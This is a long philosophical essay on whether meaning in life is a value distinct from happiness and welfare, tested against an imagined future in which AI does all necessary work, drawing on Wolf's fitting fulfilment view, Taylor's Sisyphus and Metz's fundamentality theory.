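# Meaning in life as a value separate from happiness in a future run by AI

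## The question and the terms it needs

Meaning in life is a value that a person's life can have to a greater or lesser degree. Several contemporary philosophers, including Susan Wolf and Thaddeus Metz, hold that it differs from happiness, so someone could live pleasantly for eighty years and still have a life with little meaning. Advanced AI raises this possibility for whole populations, because we can now imagine everyone being happy but having nothing left to do that anybody needs.

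### Contented dependence

Nyholm and Rüther (2023), in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, describe a day in something close to such a future. A smart fridge and a phone app decide what a person has for breakfast. A self-driving car takes the person to work and suggests a stop at the gym because its seat has detected a small weight gain, and the person agrees. At work, the person mostly supervises robots and other AI systems, and approves software recommendations when a human has to take responsibility. Afterwards, an app suggests flowers for the person's partner, a language model drafts the message, and the person picks a version from a menu. The person often talks to a chatbot instead of calling a friend. The couple meet only on days when a system they both use predicts that they will be in the right mood.

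Nyholm and Rüther ask whether such a life deserves pride or admiration. Many readers will want to answer no, but it is hard to tell what they are reacting to. Some of the day's problems have little to do with machines doing the work. The chatbot has displaced a friend, the partner receives affectionate messages that the person did not write, and the person, as described, may not enjoy any of it. The person also still has a job of sorts, with some responsibility.

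Contented dependence is a purer case. In this imagined future, AI does all the necessary work, including growing food, running hospitals, doing science and keeping the peace. People spend their days as they like, with real friends if they want them, and everyone stays satisfied. Nobody goes short of anything, and nobody coerces anyone, which includes drugging people or deceiving them into contentment.

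The stipulation rules out most of the familiar complaints about automation, such as poverty, boredom and humiliation. If people in this world were bored, almost everyone would agree that something had gone wrong, and we would need no special value to explain what. With boredom excluded, anything still missing must be something a satisfied person can lack. The scenario is therefore useful for isolating a value, but it is a poor forecast. Real people in a fully automated economy might be miserable, which would be a serious but separate problem.

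The redundancy half of the scenario is less remote than the contentment half, at least in research on AI itself and if the laboratories' reports about themselves can be trusted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, though OpenAI added that humans are "still central" to the work. Anthropic's latest figure is from August, when by its own measure its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leading" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

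### Meaning and happiness

The meaning *of* life, in the usual philosophical sense, is a cosmic purpose that God or something else outside humanity might give to the human race or the universe. Whether such a purpose exists does not obviously depend on whether people or AI do the work. Meaning *in* life belongs to a particular person's life, or to part of it. Nyholm and Rüther report broad agreement on typical examples: raising children wisely, a romantic relationship that works, volunteering for a charity, showing a refined skill, advancing science, and making works of art. Some philosophers group these under the old heading of "the True, the Good and the Beautiful". Most people in the field keep meaning apart from morality, and the examples show why. A moral failing may take meaning away from a life, but a composer's symphonies can add meaning to hers without being a moral accomplishment.

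Philosophers in this field also generally think meaning has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Money has no final value on most views, since it is good only for what it buys. If meaning were likewise good only because it tends to make people cheerful or healthy, people would no longer need it in a world that provided cheerfulness and health directly.

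Felt meaning is a person's own sense that their life is meaningful, and it is what surveys measure. Metz (2009), in *Happiness and Meaningfulness*, takes meaning itself to be the feature of a life that would make such a belief true, so a person can be wrong about having it. Rüther, in *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics*, a post for the Blog of the APA, sorts the competing theories into three families. Subjectivists locate meaning in experiences such as a sense of purpose or emotional engagement. Objectivists locate it in a person's connection to things whose value does not depend on whether the person likes them or believes in them. Hybrid theories require both. In the best known of these, Wolf's, meaning comes from active, loving engagement with projects that have objective worth. Fulfilment, the good feeling of doing what one loves and sees as worth doing, is the subjective part of her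 account.

The choice between these families affects how we judge contented dependence. A pure subjectivist would say that if people there feel that their lives are meaningful, then their lives are meaningful. We have stipulated only that they are satisfied, which may fall short of felt meaning, but we could easily stipulate felt meaning as well. Only someone who thinks that meaning has an objective side can worry that it could vanish without anyone noticing.

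Happiness, by contrast, is how good a life feels from the inside, including pleasure and contentment. Metz argues that "happy" and "meaningful" have different definitions, because "unhappy but meaningful life" and "happy but meaningless life" are not contradictions. The same things could still make a life both happy and meaningful, so he also gives examples of lives that have one without the other. Some people have created great art while depressed, and others have given up their own peace to fight injustice. His examples of happy but meaningless lives are people whom drugs keep passive and upbeat, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, people in a machine that gives them the vivid illusion of doing interesting things, and people whom a charlatan has made to feel special.

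These examples show that a life can have either happiness or meaning without the other. They are weaker evidence about contented dependence than they look, because each of the happy but meaningless lives involves manipulation or illusion, and the stipulation rules out both. A reader who recoils from Huxley's drugged citizens may be recoiling from the drugging. The examples don't show whether that reader would still recoil if the citizens were clear-headed, well informed and free, but unnecessary.

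Metz also argues that a life is happy largely because of what the person feels, but meaningful mainly because of what the person does, which includes deliberate thought. He considers an objection from Viktor Frankl, the psychiatrist who wrote about the Nazi concentration camps and held that prisoners could find meaning in their attitude to their suffering. Metz grants that attitudes can add some meaning, but denies that they could make a life meaningful on balance, since a person who only wished that others would be helped, and was glad when they were, would not have helped anyone. If he is right, AI can bring about the experiences that make people happy, but it cannot act for them and leave the action theirs. People in contented dependence are still free to act, but nothing important depends on whether they do.

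### Welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The word does not mean the same thing as happiness. A woman whose husband deceives her for decades, and who never finds out, may be exactly as happy as she would have been in a faithful marriage. Whether her life has gone as well for her depends on which of the three standard theories of welfare is right.

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Pleasure here includes quiet contentment, and pain includes grief. On this view welfare is happiness, so the deceived wife has lost nothing as long as the deception never makes her experience worse.

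The desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a life goes well for someone to the extent that they get what they want. Many versions count only the wants the person would keep if they were fully informed. A want is satisfied when the wanted thing actually happens, whether or not the person ever learns of it. If a wife wants a faithful husband and her husband secretly has an affair, then on this view her life goes worse for her than she knows.

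Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them or gets pleasure from them. The lists vary, but they commonly include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and usually pleasure as well. Achievement here means a valuable result that a person brings about through their own effort and skill.

An example from Metz helps distinguish desire satisfaction from happiness. A blind man wants a red house, and one night somebody paints his house red, but nobody ever tells him. Metz concludes that the man is no happier for getting what he wanted, which seems right. A desire theorist about welfare can agree and still hold that the man's life now goes slightly better for him.

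The stipulation of contented dependence fixes how people feel, which settles their welfare only if hedonism is true. Anyone who infers from people's happiness alone that they have lost no welfare is therefore assuming hedonism. On a desire theory, welfare depends on whether people get what they want. A woman who wants malaria gone gets her wish when an AI eradicates it. If she wants to help eradicate it, that desire goes unfulfilled, however cheerful she is, unless it fades once there is nothing left for her to do. On an objective list theory that counts achievement, a contented population with few achievements may be worse off without feeling it.

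Welfarism is the claim that only welfare matters in itself, so nothing is lost unless someone is worse off. It leaves open what welfare consists in, so a welfarist can be a hedonist or hold either of the other theories. The hedonist version implies most directly that a humanity living in contented dependence has lost nothing.

That verdict is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. In every society so far, useful work has been how people got food, security, health and the respect of their neighbours, so they naturally came to value usefulness itself. They could go on valuing it even when they no longer need it for those things. Few people with running water regret that nobody depends on them to carry it from the well, and a welfarist will ask why curing diseases should be any different once the cures arrive anyway. Each person in contented dependence can also sincerely say that they would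 change nothing about their life. If their lives also go as well for them as lives ever did, the critic has to point to a loss that nobody in particular suffers. Anyone who thinks that meaning has final value apart from welfare must either accept such losses or explain how a life can get worse in one respect without getting worse for the person living it.

### Two questions in one

Nyholm and Rüther call this loss a meaningfulness gap. It arises when AI takes over tasks that gave people's lives meaning and they have nothing else meaningful to do. They model it on the better-known "responsibility gap", in which AI takes over decisions for which humans used to answer and no one is left who properly can. The condition about alternatives is important, as Nyholm and Rüther recognise. They also present the opposite argument, that AI acts as a "meaning-booster" if it takes over only meaningless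 tasks and so frees time for better things. Which of the two occurs depends on which tasks AI takes over.

In his post for the Blog of the APA, Rüther adds a way to assess the size of such gaps. One first asks which task has gone and what kind of value went with it, then how far the loss extends: whether the AI replaces all or part of the task, whether people keep a veto, how many people are affected and for how long. One can only then judge how serious the gap is, since a gain in health or safety might outweigh a loss of meaning. He warns against treating every automated chore as a catastrophe and against assuming that efficiency or enjoyment always matters more than meaning. By his criteria, the loss in contented dependence is nearly as extensive as possible, because it covers every necessary task, affects everyone and is permanent. The gap need not be total, though, because much of what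 people do was never necessary.

Contented dependence makes many of people's projects redundant. A project is redundant if its result would come about equally well, or better, without the person pursuing it. For example, a translator's work on a novel is redundant if her version is no better than the one a machine would have produced, though she may still love the work and do it well.

The claim that a contented humanity would lose meaning but no welfare is therefore true only if meaning is a value separate from welfare and redundancy removes all or a good part of people's meaning.

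If meaning is separate from happiness but redundancy leaves it intact, because the translator's work is as meaningful as it ever was, then life in contented dependence might be fine, and the critics have mistaken being needed for doing something worthwhile. If redundancy does destroy meaning, but meaning is one ingredient of welfare, a position with serious defenders, then people in contented dependence are worse off in a way they cannot feel, and a welfarist has as much reason to object as anyone. And if meaning has no value beyond the satisfaction it brings, redundancy could remove it from every life without making anyone worse off, since their satisfaction is stipulated.

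## A contented Sisyphus and Susan Wolf's account of meaning

Redundancy can take meaning out of a life only by removing something that meaning requires. Susan Wolf's account of what meaning requires, the best known modern one, grew partly out of a disagreement about the myth of Sisyphus. Sisyphus betrays the gods' secrets to mortals, and the gods punish him by making him roll a stone to the top of a hill. The stone always rolls back down, and he has to roll it up again, forever.

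### Taylor's Sisyphus

Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, uses Sisyphus to work out what makes a life meaningless. He concludes that Sisyphus's life is meaningless because nothing comes of his work. It would be no more meaningful if the stone were a pebble that he could carry up with ease, or if he pushed a different stone each time. To test his answer, Taylor supposes that the stones stay at the top and become part of a beautiful temple that lasts. The labour then has a point. One could still say that it wasn't worth the trouble, but one couldn't call Sisyphus's life wholly meaningless.

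In Taylor's next version, the stones still roll back, but the gods put a substance into Sisyphus's veins that gives him an insatiable desire to roll them. As soon as he gets one to the top, he is restless to start on another, and since he will never run out of rolling, his punishment now seems like heaven to him. Taylor at first insists that this adds no meaning, because exactly the same things happen as before. But by the end of the essay, he decides that this Sisyphus has a meaning "incomparably better" than the temple could give him.

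Taylor argues for this by supposing that Sisyphus hates the rolling but badly wants the temple, and finishes it after ages of toil. Sisyphus can then rest and admire it for eternity, which Taylor thinks would be infinitely boring. Taylor also thinks human achievements look much like the stones when seen from far enough away. People build houses and nations, these fall into ruin, and their descendants start again. If meaning depended on lasting results, nobody would have any. Yet the builders didn't find their lives empty while they were building, so Taylor concludes that meaning comes from within, from having the will to do what one is doing.

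The temple argument compares unequal cases. The temple builder hates his work and then has nothing left to do, whereas the stone-lover enjoys his work and never runs out of it. A fairer comparison would be with a Sisyphus who loves building and always has another temple to build. Most people would surely prefer his life to the stone-lover's, and nothing in Taylor's argument counts against it. The argument from ruins sets a very high standard, since Taylor says the temple would have to keep adding beauty to the world for the rest of time. A doctor who saves a child has achieved something even if the child dies at ninety. So Taylor gives good reason to think that results are not enough without love of the work, but he does not show that love of the work is enough by itself.

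Taylor considers birds that fly across the globe and back every year, and says that a cage with plenty of food and protection would be no salvation for them, because "it is the doing that counts for them". An AI that supplied everything would differ from such a cage, because people in contented dependence could still practise medicine or do research. If only the doing counts, it shouldn't matter to them that the AI would produce the results anyway. On this view, automation threatens meaning only if it prevents people from starting new tasks or stops them wanting to.

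Taylor later gave up this view. In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, he holds that a life is meaningful only if it is creative, and rolling a stone is not creative, however much Sisyphus loves it.

### Wolf's reply

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, a pair of lectures at Princeton, calls Taylor's character "Sisyphus Fulfilled" and uses him to test the popular advice to find your passion and pursue it. She agrees with much of that advice. Fulfilment differs from the pleasure of a roller coaster or an ice cream sundae, and people willingly put up with stress and anxiety for its sake when they write books or look after sick friends. But if only the feeling matters, someone lastingly fulfilled by smoking pot all day, or by devotion to a pet goldfish, has as good a life as anyone. Wolf suspects that many readers will hesitate over such cases partly because they dislike judging other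 people's lives. Sisyphus is easier to discuss because he is too stylised to represent anyone we might insult.

Wolf says that Taylor's drug stops Sisyphus from finding his task boring but leaves the task as futile as before. Many people will therefore feel that his life lacks something desirable. We have assumed that his life is as good as it can be from the inside, so what he lacks must be an objective feature of what he is doing rather than an experience.

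Wolf then tries to imagine how anyone could find stone-rolling fulfilling, and can think of only two ways. The drug may make Sisyphus see something in stone-rolling that isn't there, in which case he is deluded. Or it may have dulled his intelligence and imagination, so that he no longer notices the futility or can't compare his task with better ones, in which case he is diminished. Either way he is worse off in at least one respect than before the drug, though Wolf doesn't claim he must be worse off overall. Since he has to roll stones anyway, one can reasonably think it is better that he enjoy it, and also that it would be better still not to be Sisyphus.

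She finds delusion the more plausible explanation because she takes fulfilment to include something like a judgement, which can be wrong. To find an activity fulfilling, a person has to see it as good or worthwhile in some way that doesn't depend on their liking it. Eating a perfectly ripe peach can give intense pleasure, but nobody would naturally call it fulfilling.

A hedonist will reject all of this and say that neither Sisyphus nor the deceived wife is harmed by a mistake that never causes a bad moment. Wolf grants that, by the hedonist's standard, the drug simply improves Sisyphus's life. Her argument may still persuade people who would not want such a drug for their own children, even if it were guaranteed to work, and who would like to understand why they would not.

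### What a meaningful life requires

Wolf calls her hybrid theory the fitting fulfilment view. She writes that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on it.

The subjective part is that a person must care fairly deeply about something, instead of being bored by or alienated from most of what she does. She might care about a person, philosophy, the cello or a garden. Wolf gives the example of staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume for Halloween. She does it out of love for her daughter, not because it is good for herself or because she thinks she has a duty to do it. An assembly-line worker, by contrast, may know that his work is valuable and still take no pride in it, and Wolf thinks he can reasonably feel that his life lacks meaning.

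Objective worth involves two requirements that are easy to confuse. First, the project must serve or realise some good besides the person's own. Writing a good book can meet this requirement, but eating fine chocolates is good only for the eater. Second, the person's own opinion must not determine whether the project is valuable. A young lawyer may wrongly see his defence of an unscrupulous company as a noble act of justice. People also make the opposite mistake, as Tolstoy did when he for a time saw no value in his own novels.

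Wolf counts a wide range of projects as worthy, including friendship, political causes, art, knowledge, and excellence as a runner or a pastry chef. From the examples that seem to fail, she guesses that usefulness and challenge both make a project a better candidate, because many of the failures are useless and many are so mechanical that they would bore a person of ordinary ability. AI affects these two differently. In contented dependence, a difficult sonata is still a challenge, but nobody would go without anything if a given person stopped working.

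Wolf also requires active engagement. A person must create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise affirm the valuable thing, not just recognise its value and feel warmly about it. Someone who spends his days happily reading about an AI's medical discoveries loves something of great worth but does nothing with it. He would have a better claim to a meaningful life if he studied the discoveries closely and taught them to others, even though he had discovered nothing himself.

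Finally, the love and the worth have to be connected. Wolf supposes that, unknown to Sisyphus, his stone-rolling scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community and spread disease. If he doesn't care about this benefit, she sees no reason to call his life more meaningful than before. She says the same of a pot smoker whose drifting smoke happens to relieve the pain of an AIDS patient next door.

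This limits what a benevolent AI could do for people by rearranging the world around them. For instance, it might design their favourite games so that the moves produced data for drug research. If the players neither knew nor cared, they would be like Sisyphus scaring the vultures. If they knew and began to play partly for the patients' sake, their love and the worth of the result would be connected, at least as long as the research used the data.

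Wolf also needs what she calls a proportionality condition, because almost anything has some value independent of the person who likes it. A goldfish's comfort is perhaps worth a little, no matter who cares about it. The problem with a life that revolves around a goldfish seems to be that the fish doesn't merit so much time and energy, particularly given what else the owner could be doing.

The part about alternatives has an odd consequence in a world run by AI. If the goldfish lover is at fault partly because she could have been nursing the sick, she is less at fault once machines nurse the sick better than she could. But the fault probably doesn't disappear. We would sympathise with a castaway who devoted herself to a goldfish because she had no other company, but we would also think she was making the best of a bad situation. The merit of the fish seems to matter as well as the merit of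 the alternatives, and Wolf offers no formula for weighing them.

### Who decides what has worth

Wolf considers the objection that her account is elitist, since a professor who ranks the cello above sudoku may only be describing the tastes of her class. She phrases the objection as "Who's to say?" and answers "no one in particular". She admits that her examples reflect bourgeois American values, but denies that professional ethicists, or any other group, have special authority on the question. People pick up their first ideas of what is worthwhile in childhood, and improve them by having to justify them and by learning about other ways of life. Wolf also expects that almost anything many people have valued over a long time really is valuable.

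The psychologist Jonathan Haidt was not reassured, and his comments appear with Wolf's reply in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf 2010), the book version of the lectures. Haidt describes a student whose childhood love of horses led her to competitions, the history of horses, her choice of university and most of her close friends. He calls this "vital engagement", meaning absorption in an activity that has gradually tied a person to a tradition and a community. He thinks the student has found meaning, although her riding does nothing for anyone else, and he worries that a theory of objective value might one day imply that it is meaningless. He also thinks we don't need such a theory to explain why lawn mower racing makes a poor centre for a life, because hardly anyone could become vitally engaged in it.

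The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, another commentator in the book, says something similar about the goldfish. She thinks no normal adult finds complete fulfilment in a goldfish. Anyone who claims to is probably wrong about what goes on in the fish's mind, or is too depressed to remember what fulfilment feels like. She then imagines a child with an intellectual disability, living in an institution, who learns with immense effort to look after a goldfish. He gains skill, pride and more contact with other people, and Arpaly thinks the fish does give his life meaning. A goldfish is worth the same in both cases, so she explains the difference by what human beings need, without mentioning objective value.

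Wolf tells Haidt that nobody has the standing to declare his student's riding worthless, and that anyone who wants to know its value should ask people familiar with it, such as the student. She adds that everyone faces some risk, because the things we love might turn out not to be worth it. She replies to both Arpaly and Haidt that they have changed the subject from feeling fulfilled to meeting natural human needs. That idea is respectable and goes back at least to Aristotle, but she asks why doing what comes naturally should make a life meaningful, when a person's nature might be belligerent or merely imitative. The idea also leaves out whether the life is one to be proud of.

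If Haidt and Arpaly are right, people who are content to depend on AI have little to worry about. The riders would keep their horses, their friends and their history, and would meet their needs for challenge and company whether or not their riding benefited anyone else. On Wolf's account, we would also have to know whether riding is worth the time it takes, and she has no general test for that.

Wolf's view requires only that people can be mistaken about what is worth doing, and she does not claim that value is built into the fabric of the universe. But she admits that she has not found a theory that explains how such mistakes are possible. One option is that things are valuable because a community values them. But if one person can be wrong, it is hard to see why five thousand people can't be, and the history of art and morals suggests that whole societies have been. Another option is that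 things are valuable if a rational, perceptive and well-informed judge would value them. Wolf finds this more promising, but she doesn't see why an imaginary judge's approval should create value when real people's approval does not. If the judge only detects value that is already there, we still don't know what value is. She calls the matter an unsolved cluster of problems.

Wolf's lack of a theory of objective worth does not refute her account. People could tell the sick from the healthy long before anyone had a good theory of disease, and they can likewise agree that Sisyphus's work is futile. The lack of a theory is a bigger problem for contented dependence, where the hard cases are very different from rolling a stone. The redundant translator's work might have worth because translation is a worthwhile kind of activity, because the finished book is good, or only if she adds something that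 readers would otherwise lack. The phrase "objective worth" is compatible with all three views, which lead to different conclusions about the translator's work.

### Whether meaning requires fulfilment

Other critics, including Metz, Ben Bramble and Aaron Smuts, object to the subjective half of Wolf's view and deny that meaning requires fulfilment. If a woman spends forty years relieving other people's suffering and does it well, but mostly feels tired, it seems wrong to conclude that her life had no meaning.

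Robert Adams, in his comments in Wolf's book, discusses Claus von Stauffenberg, who tried to assassinate Hitler on July 20, 1944. The plot failed, and hundreds of people died as a result, including Stauffenberg. Someone who spoke to him that evening thought he looked "indescribably sad". Adams thinks it practically certain that Stauffenberg still found his life meaningful. But even if despair had convinced him in that moment that it was meaningless, Adams says, we shouldn't conclude that he was right. Adams suggests that Wolf drop fulfilment and require only that a person act coherently out of love for something.

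In her reply, Wolf concedes that the word "fulfilment" wrongly suggests pleasure and success. She also accepts that no single feeling runs through all meaningful lives, since writing a book or raising a child can involve long periods of boredom and frustration. She would now allow a range of attitudes, including love, excitement and absorption. But she doesn't think love is always enough. A housewife may truly love her family, and a conscripted soldier his country, yet both may still feel trapped in lives that don't suit them. Such people might well say that their lives lack meaning.

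This defence is only partly convincing. The housewife does lack something, but it may just be fulfilment, which everyone agrees is good to have. Wolf herself says it would go too far to call such lives utterly meaningless. Her vultures example doesn't settle the matter either, because Sisyphus neither knows nor cares about the people he protects. If he found out about them and decided to keep rolling for their sake, hating every minute, his life would seem to have a good deal of meaning, and he would have gained a purpose, not a good feeling. So it may be enough, on the subjective side, to care about the valuable thing and act for its sake, with fulfilment as a further good that adds to the meaning. Wolf's concessions bring her close to this view, though she would still say that years of alienation make a life less meaningful than it should be.

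The dispute affects how much meaning people would lose if AI took over their work. If meaning requires some fulfilment, then much necessary work, such as labour in fields and on assembly lines, has given people little meaning, and they would lose little when machines took it over. If grim but useful labour can be enough, the same work may have supplied much of the meaning in ordinary people's lives. The objection from Metz, Bramble and Smuts therefore helps the case that contented dependence would be a great loss, while Wolf's original view helps the case that the loss would be small.

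### What ordinary people call a meaningful life

Wolf starts from what most people, or wise people, already believe, and she treats her view's ability to explain and reconcile those beliefs as a point in its favour, so evidence about ordinary beliefs matters to her case. Surveys of felt meaning don't provide that evidence, because they don't cover what people think a meaningful life is. *What makes a life meaningful* (2022) points out that there is plenty of research on what leads people to experience meaning but very little on their concept of it. The study tested hypotheses from philosophers, notably Wolf, by having people judge the lives of others.

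Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson (2021), in *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life*, used the same kind of judgement in six experiments with 2,539 participants. They tested whether people judge the meaning of someone else's life by that person's states of mind, such as interest, engagement and fulfilment, or by objective conditions, such as the person's effects on others. Both mattered independently in the first two experiments. In the next two, good states of mind made a life seem more meaningful even when they came from a senseless activity, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. In the last two, participants did not think that people engaged in morally bad activities had meaningful lives, even if those people felt fulfilled.

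The contented dictionary copier closely resembles Sisyphus Fulfilled, and the participants' judgments of him fit poorly with Wolf's account. On her view, fulfilment should add little or no meaning when the activity is worthless, because meaning arises only when someone loves something worth loving. Ordinary people seem instead to think that fulfilment and worth each add some meaning separately. This partly supports Taylor, who thought that Sisyphus's new passion gave his life a meaning for him. Yet the results on immoral lives count against the idea that a person's own enthusiasm is enough for meaning.

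Wolf has a partial reply. She doesn't claim to capture every use of the word "meaningful", and some participants may have meant only that the copier's life was meaningful to him. She also holds that whole societies can be wrong about value, so a majority of participants can be too. But she starts from common beliefs, so she needs to explain why this one should be set aside.

If people judged contented dependence in the same way, they would probably give it a mixed verdict, counting any fulfilment the inhabitants had in favour of their lives and their lack of effect on others against them. This prediction deserves only modest confidence, because it extends findings about single lives to a whole population. It does suggest that neither "they have lost nothing" nor "their lives are meaningless" is simply common sense.

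### Delusion and diminishment in contented dependence

Wolf argues that the happy Sisyphus must be either deluded or diminished, and her argument looks as if it should also apply to people whom AI has made redundant. A doctor might believe that her patients depend on her. Nobody has lied to her, but she has never looked at the public records, which show that a diagnostic system would have caught everything she caught. Her fulfilment, like the deluded Sisyphus's, rests partly on a false belief.

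The doctor's mistake is smaller than that of Sisyphus, who wrongly thinks that stone-rolling is worth doing. Healing is worth doing, and she is wrong only about what would happen if she stopped. Her error therefore threatens only whatever part of her life's meaning comes from her patients' dependence on her. Believing that they depend on her isn't enough to supply that part. Wolf compares the interest in having a meaningful life to the interest in not being alone, which we don't satisfy just by feeling that we have company.

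Telling the doctor the truth would show how much the belief matters to her. She might carry on because she likes medicine and her patients. She might also feel that she had wasted ten years, in which case her contentment depended on not looking at the records. Contented dependence would be much less stable if many doctors were of the second kind, since anyone could upset them by telling them the truth. For people to be permanently satisfied without being deceived, they must be satisfied even when they know that nobody needs their work.

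The doctor's grandchildren may never have believed otherwise. Suppose they grew up with AI doing all the necessary work and never wonder whether their lives have meaning. Their silence is weak evidence that their lives are diminished. Wolf thinks that a person whose life is meaningful may never need to think about it. Arpaly observes, in Wolf's book, that people who act for the love of art are thinking about art, not about the meaning of their own lives. But Wolf also denies that the worth of people's projects becomes irrelevant to them just because they never ask about it. So the grandchildren might be silent whether their lives have a great deal of meaning or very little.

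Diminishment in Wolf's sense is losing the ability to notice futility or to imagine something better. We could look for it by giving the grandchildren the diary of a surgeon who worked before automation. If they understand why she was proud of her work, can imagine wanting such a life, and still prefer their own, they have the abilities that the drugged Sisyphus may have lost. If they can't understand her pride, they have lost something, even though nobody drugged them. They could all be satisfied with their lives in either case.

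The argument also doesn't apply to people who are content without being fulfilled, since Wolf's two possibilities were supposed to explain how someone could find a worthless activity *fulfilling*. A man who spends his days on the beach eating peaches, knows that this does nobody else any good, and enjoys it anyway has made no mistake. He may be as clever and imaginative as anyone. On Wolf's view his life lacks meaning if that is all it contains, but she can't explain what is wrong with it by pointing to a defect in his mind.

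Wolf has to explain instead why meaning itself would be worth having. Her main answer is that people have an interest in being able to see their lives as valuable from a point of view other than their own, which she links to self-esteem and the wish not to be alone. She thinks this interest is widespread but not universal. A welfarist can reply that if the man on the beach has this interest, he is missing something that matters to him, and his welfare may well be lower as a result, but if he doesn't have it, lacking meaning leaves none of his interests unsatisfied. Wolf points out that people can have an interest without putting it into words. That helps her answer the welfarist about people who would be troubled if they stopped to think, but not about someone who has thought the matter through and isn't troubled. A critic who holds that this person is also missing something needs a reason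 to value meaning that doesn't depend on the person's interest in it.

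## Great lives and Thaddeus Metz's account of meaning

Thaddeus Metz builds his account of meaning on lives like Nelson Mandela's. People admire Mandela without asking whether he wanted to lead a meaningful life. If some lives deserve admiration whatever the people living them wanted, a critic can say that the contented man on the beach is missing something, even though he doesn't feel its absence, because he does nothing that anyone has reason to admire.

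### Six admired lives

Metz (2011), in *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, starts with six people whose lives he expects readers to agree had great meaning: Mother Teresa and Mandela for morality, Darwin and Einstein for inquiry, and Dostoyevsky and Picasso for art. He relies on their popular reputations, so his argument would not suffer if a biographer showed that the real Mother Teresa was less saintly. He calls a life meaningful, roughly, if it deserves substantial pride or admiration, or if it contains what is most worth striving for apart from one's own pleasure. Great meaning is the amount found in these six lives, which might earn someone a Nobel Prize. Ordinary meaning is what the rest of us can hope to get from raising children, keeping friends or doing a job well. Metz offered a theory only of great meaning in this paper, and hoped to "work our way down" to ordinary lives later.

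Metz finds it surprisingly hard to say what the six have in common. The philosopher Moritz Schlick emphasised absorption, the way people at their best lose themselves in an activity as children do in play. But Mother Teresa was probably not absorbed when she changed bedpans, and people also become absorbed in soap operas and video games. Richard Taylor's later answer, creativity, doesn't fit her either, because there is nothing original about comforting the sick. Neil Levy thinks the greatest meaning comes from working towards goals nobody can reach, such as perfect justice, because our idea of the goal changes as we get closer. Metz replies that Mandela's life was great because he reached an achievable goal, ending apartheid.

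### The fundamentality theory

Metz answers that all six used their reason to deal constructively with the deepest conditions of human life. In the 2011 version of his account, moral, intellectual and artistic work gives a life great meaning to the extent that a person rises above her animal nature by directing her reason, positively and substantially, towards fundamental conditions of human existence.

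Reason here includes argument, deliberate action, and desires and emotions that respond to a person's judgement. A person must also use it substantially. An heir who sends Oxfam a cheque he can easily afford may help people take charge of their lives, but he does so without hard work, devotion or planning. Someone who has memorised E=mc² knows a fundamental fact but, unlike a physicist, can't show how it explains other facts.

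A positive orientation is constructive, as when someone produces, protects, reveals or respects something. Planning a murder may take a lot of intelligence, but the murderer destroys another person's ability to choose.

A condition is fundamental if it causes or explains many other conditions in the same domain. The fact that water is H2O, unlike the fact that it is tasteless, explains much else about water. Metz distinguishes fundamental conditions from merely necessary ones. Human history could continue only because no asteroid wiped us out, but that doesn't explain why people marry or go to war.

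In *Fundamental conditions of human existence as the ground of life's meaning*, a later defence of the theory, Metz (2014) contrasts great achievements with trivial ones. Mandela struggled for more than thirty years against a system that stunted black South Africans' choices, and people's choices explain much of how their lives go. If he had trimmed their toenails or cured their bad breath instead, he would have helped them with something that has little bearing on the rest of their lives. Einstein discovered how space and time work, which explains a vast number of other facts. If he had counted the redheads in Beiseker, Alberta, he would have found a truth that explains hardly anything else. Picasso's *Guernica* is about war, and nobody can understand much of human history without understanding war. Metz thinks a novella about dust would be trivial by comparison, although dust is familiar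 to everyone. The art example is the least secure of the three because a good enough writer might use dust to tell us something about death, though Metz could answer that the book would then really be about death.

Metz's book *Meaning in Life* (2013) extends the theory to lives with any amount of meaning. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes its full statement, which adds several clauses. A person can gain meaning by opposing what threatens fundamental conditions as well as by supporting them, so fighting a plague counts. But she must not violate certain moral constraints against degrading sacrifice. For example, a doctor gains little or no meaning from saving five people if he does it by killing a patient who has a cold and using the patient's organs. A life also has more meaning if its worse parts cause better parts later on, in a way that makes a compelling and ideally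 original story, as when a former addict founds a clinic. Some actions subtract meaning, so someone who blows up the Sphinx or tortures people for fun has done worse, in terms of meaning, than someone who did nothing.

### Getting what one wants and producing good results

Metz rejects subjectivism because it implies that Sisyphus would have a meaningful life if he merely wanted to roll his stone and did so. The same would be true of someone who wanted only to collect bottle caps and did nothing else. A subjectivist might add that the desire must survive careful reflection, but someone odd enough could reflect carefully and still want to collect bottle caps. Metz compares such repairs to a game of Whac-A-Mole, because the problem keeps reappearing elsewhere. His argument depends on readers agreeing that the collector's life lacks meaning. Many people probably agree only in part, given that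 participants in the experiments on ordinary judgements found some meaning in the life of the contented dictionary copier.

Metz also denies the consequentialist view that a life's meaning is just the amount of good the person produces. On that view, people living in contented dependence would have very little meaning in their lives if AI produced nearly all the good. In 2011, he objected that we are much surer that rescuing thousands of Jewish children from the Warsaw Ghetto gave a life great meaning than that the rescue will have extremely good results in the long run. That seems true, but a consequentialist can reply that the children's survival is already a very good result, and one we can be sure of.

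The book has three further arguments, which Wells (2015), in *Meaning in Consequences*, sets out and disputes:

- **Means.** Robert Nozick imagined a machine that brings about any result at the push of a button. Metz thinks that someone who used it to help a poor community would gain less meaning than someone who worked hard to help.
- **Distribution.** A talented couple calculate that they will produce slightly more good overall if the wife stays at home and supports her husband's career. Metz denies that she would have the more meaningful life by doing so, because it matters whether she realises the good in her own life or in someone else's.
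- **Attitude.** A Mother Teresa who felt alienated from her work would have had a less meaningful life than one who embraced it, even if both helped just as many people.

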